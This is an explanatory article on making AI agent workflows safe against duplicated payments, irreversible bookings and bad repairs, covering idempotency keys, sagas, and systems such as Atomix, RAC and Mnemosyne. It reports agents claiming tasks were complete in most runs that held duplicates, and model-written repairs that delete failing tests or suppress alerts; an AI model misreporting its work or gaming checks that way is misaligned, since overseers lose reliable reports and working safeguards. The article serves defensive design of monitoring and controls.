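An unreliable check can lead to more duplicates than no check. Agents duplicated 13% of the changes they had no means of checking, compared with 28% to 31% of those they could check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, but when they could, they relied on a result that might be out of date. In another test, GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check before any retry. The model then asked the operator less often, and duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%. Agents also reported the task as completed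 in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so the monitor should look for duplicates in the services' records and not in the agent's report.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request, such as "trip 417, flight". The service carries out at most one request with each key and returns the original result if the caller repeats the request. The workflow can then resend the payment request until it gets a reply, whether the first attempt was lost, completed or still on its way.

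The service has to record the key and the payment together, so that a crash cannot lose only one of them. It also has to keep the key for as long as the caller might retry. The caller has to send the key with the first attempt and reuse it unchanged for every retry. When Li let every simulated service accept keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents resent 432 delayed requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. Duplicates resulted from 68% of the 56 delayed requests whose first attempt had no key, and from both requests resent with a new key.

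It is therefore safer for the harness to create the key and store it before the first attempt. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its content and a coarse timestamp. If the harness recomputed such a key for a late retry, the timestamp might have changed. The key would then differ, and the service would treat the retry as a new purchase.

Idempotency keys help only if the service supports them. Sah and colleagues attached keys to every change, but the services supported them in only three of the 12 workflows. Agents recovered every time in those three. Across all 12, recovery rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, and with so few workflows the true average gain could be close to zero. Five workflows with no protection against repeats produced a duplicate in every run.

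Engineers should also look for retries below the workflow, because many networking libraries resend failed requests automatically, before any model or monitor can check what happened. When Li imitated this behaviour, the share of runs with exactly the intended effects fell from 72% to 50%. Engineers should turn off automatic retries for any payment without a key.

### Sagas and the trip that went over budget

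Once the workflow has confirmed that a call took effect, it may be able to undo the call. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for this purpose in 1987. A saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensation. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps, usually starting with the most recent.

For a hotel booking, the compensation is a cancellation. The service has to offer a cancellation operation, return a reference that identifies the booking, and state any deadline or fee. The cancellation should also be safe to repeat, because it can time out too. Even a successful compensation cannot undo some effects, such as an email that has already been sent.

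Trofimov and Novikov's trip example shows what happens when a step has no compensation. To save time, an agent books a 900 EUR flight and a 700 EUR hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the 1,500 EUR budget, so the workflow aborts. It cancels the hotel and tries to cancel the flight, but the ticket is non-refundable, so the traveller loses 900 EUR and has no trip.

The compensations ran as designed. The mistake was buying something irreversible before checking the total. If the workflow could not get both prices in advance, it could have requested a one-hour hold on the seat from the airline, or booked a cancellable hotel first and bought the flight only if the total was within budget.

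The flight was already paid for, and a 600 EUR hotel would have kept the trip within budget, so replacing the hotel would have been better than cancelling everything. The Toronto framework for BPEL processes searched for such alternatives and let the user choose.

### Eight anomalies and what tool descriptions leave out

Trofimov and Novikov list the over-budget trip as one of eight anomalies in which every call may work but the combined effects are wrong.

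| Anomaly | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A workflow pays an invoice again after a timeout, and both payments go through | An idempotency key |
| Missing committed effect | A workflow assumes that an unconfirmed payment succeeded, and completes the order without it | A reliable status query |
| Orphaned compensation | A workflow refunds a payment that may never have happened | A refund that first checks for the payment |
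| Uncompensated residue | An aborted trip leaves a non-refundable flight | A temporary hold, or a cancellation that works |
| Premature externalization | A company sends a job offer before approval, which is then refused | A preview, or a hold that expires |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the workflow reserved and then released | A record of which steps depend on which |
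| Conflicting externalization | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same file | A rule or service that puts the changes in order |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the company withdraws it | Control over who can see the offer before it is final |

The list does not cover planning mistakes such as booking the wrong city, and Trofimov and Novikov have not proved it complete. It is most useful as a set of questions to ask about each service before a workflow goes live.

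Tool descriptions contain answers to few of these questions. None of the four yes-or-no hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) fully provides any of the capabilities needed to prevent the eight anomalies. The closest is a hint that repeating a call is safe, but it does not supply a key. Only 12.9% of the 98,291 tools in the census had a usable statement about whether they destroy anything, because the hint about destruction has no meaning for read-only tools. The census did not involve calling any of the tools, so some may be safer than their descriptions suggest.

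A later revision of MCP added experimental "tasks", which give the caller a reference for checking on a long-running request. This helps when the caller doesn't know the outcome of a request, but the reply containing the reference can get lost. Tasks also provide no way to undo a request's effects.

### Holding back effects and undoing them automatically

One way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to delay the calls that could cause them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles effects in three ways. It carries out reversible effects at once and undoes them if the workflow aborts. It buffers local changes, such as file edits, and holds irreversible calls, such as sending a confirmation email, until the workflow commits. Code does all of this, but developers have to classify each tool correctly.

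In the over-budget trip, Atomix could delay buying the non-refundable flight until code had checked the total, but the fare might rise in the meantime. If the workflow needs two irreversible purchases, the first may succeed and the second fail, and no system outside the services can prevent this.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated shop tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault on each call. Atomix completed 57% of tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 0% to 7% for six other methods. A method that saved the agent's progress and replayed from there did about as well, at 53%. Atomix had a clearer advantage in holding back irreversible actions. It stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

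Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, present a system that undoes effects after a failure. RAC logs every tool call. When one fails, it works through up to three responses:

1. If the error seems temporary, RAC retries the call, waiting between attempts.
2. If retrying does not work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, RAC compensates for the completed calls in reverse order and tells the agent what it has undone.

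Code keeps the log and controls the order of compensation. RAC uses error codes and a model to decide whether an error is temporary. Developers can specify which tool undoes which, but if they don't, a model has to infer the pairings.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, an earlier system in which models write the whole plan in advance, turn it into code and find the compensations. They also tested an ordinary agent, with and without instructions to recover. The table shows how many runs out of three succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

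| Task | Ordinary agent | With instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down briefly | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

SagaLLM tended to replan after unexpected errors. In one run without limits, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. The comparison is rough, though, because Perera and colleagues had to modify the original SagaLLM code, which did not run properly. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs, but no method passed the flight test in any run.

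RAC would also be risky for the trip workflow. Trofimov and Novikov note that it does not address unknown outcomes, so it could treat a timed-out payment as a temporary error and pay again. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Recovery would then skip a non-refundable flight without notifying anyone. When the compensation is unknown, a person should be called instead.

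### Choosing the next step from the evidence

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, deal with unknown outcomes directly. Their system keeps a set B of every state that fits the evidence so far. After an action a and an observation o, the new set is:

B′ = {f(s, a) : s ∈ B and obs(s, a) = o}

Here, f(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and obs(s, a) is what the system would then observe. Code allows an action only if it would cause no new violation in any state in the set, even an unlikely one.

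Suppose the flight payment times out and the airline guarantees that it processes or drops every request within two minutes. At first, B contains three states: the payment never arrived, it went through, or it is still on its way. An up-to-date query finds no payment, which rules out the second state. Paying again would be unsafe in the third, so the code allows only actions such as waiting. If a query after two minutes still finds no payment, only the first state remains, and the workflow can pay again.

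Using the method requires knowing how long the service keeps idempotency keys, whether its queries return up-to-date results, which actions it can reverse, and when it checks authorisation. If the approver withdraws approval while the payment is on its way, only the airline can stop it.

Looking further ahead when choosing among the allowed actions added very little in 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked up to six steps ahead, a method that looked one step ahead, and two sets of fixed rules each completed 28 cases safely. The planner saved about 2% in simulated fees compared with one of the rule sets, but took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total instead of 0.14.

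In a further test, two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, chose the actions in 29 of these cases, while code still blocked unsafe choices. With only the evidence, the models completed 9 of 58 runs safely. When they also received the planner's recommendation, they completed 30 safely, and unsafe proposals fell from 317 to 123.

Even with this advice, each model completed only 15 of the 29 cases. The fixed rules must have completed at least 20 of the same cases, since they completed 28 of the full 37. The models had at most eight attempts per case, and stronger models would probably do better, but there is little reason to have a model choose when a simple rule works. All these results depend on the system having a complete description of how the simulated services could behave, which no airline's documentation provides.

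### Rolling back a wrong answer

If a model has reasoned badly but changed nothing outside the workflow, the harness can return it to an earlier step. Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested this with the two code checks on totals and required calls. When a check failed, the harness restored the conversation to the last step that gathered facts, and the model continued from there. The table gives the share of 55 wrong runs that each version repaired, averaged over three repeats.

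| What the model received after the rollback | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The details of the failed check, often including the correct total | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The 16% is how often simple resampling succeeds by luck. Naming the failed check did much better, and it is the only version whose advantage remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of versions tested. Across all 120 runs, it raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It repaired 25 runs and broke none, because the checks had not flagged any correct answer. Each repaired run took an average of 6.4 model calls, compared with 14.7 for resampling.

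The model could correct itself once it was told where to look, even without being given the right answer. Kaynar and colleagues' supervising model sent corrective messages during runs, and these may have worked for the same reason, though in Dubey's trial, code rather than a model found the error.

Rollback did not help when a tool was broken, because the repeated call returned the same bad result. In a smaller test with five kinds of fault, it repaired only runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal (four out of five). Rollback also restores only the conversation, so any hotel booking made beforehand would remain in place.

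### Checking a repair before deploying it

If the same failure keeps coming back, the organisation may ask the composer to repair the workflow. The repair is new model-written code or a new plan, so it can be wrong in all the ways the original could. It can also stop the alarm without fixing the fault. For example, if the trip workflow keeps exceeding its budget, the composer could delete the budget check.

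In *Mnemosyne* (2026), Chang and Geng, who also developed SagaLLM, present a system built to prevent this. Models can only propose changes. Code checks each proposal against the current state and a list of declared constraints, and only accepted proposals take effect. In their example, a father's flight is delayed and a model rearranges the family's Thanksgiving journeys. The new plan uses driving times from before rush hour and leaves out Grandma's pickup. Both errors break declared constraints, so the code rejects the plan.

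Mnemosyne limits how many steps a repair may change and how many rounds of revision it may take. A repair must also either pass a check that the fault is gone or keep the evidence of the fault. Chang and Geng tested this rule with repairs that deleted a failing test or suppressed an alert. Two systems without the rule each accepted 20 such repairs. Mnemosyne accepted none of them and still accepted all eight valid repairs.

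They also asked four versions of Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models to respond to disruptions partway through a run. The code rejected 16 of the 40 proposals, four of them for explicit safety reasons, such as changing too many steps. The test is too small to show how often current models propose bad repairs, but it is reason enough to check each repair before deploying it. Mnemosyne's guarantees cover only the declared constraints. If nobody had listed Grandma's pickup as a requirement, the code could have accepted a plan that omitted it.

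For the trip workflow, the organisation should keep the budget rule somewhere the composer cannot edit it. It can then run the repaired workflow on stored replies from the failed trip and from earlier successful ones. The repaired workflow should also pass the budget test with the 700 EUR and 600 EUR hotels. If the workflow includes a model step, passing a test once is weak evidence that the repair worked, since resampling alone corrected 16% of the wrong runs in Dubey's trial.

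The final check should come just before the switch to the repaired workflow, because a service may change its interface while engineers are reviewing the repair. In 12 tests of a similar problem, Chang and Geng introduced another failure while a repair was in progress, and Mnemosyne rejected the outdated repair every time.

If a run already under way has paid for the flight, it may pay again if it restarts under the new version. The organisation can let the run finish under the old version if the fault does not affect its remaining steps. Otherwise, the new version has to continue from the run's record of completed bookings, unknown outcomes and idempotency keys.
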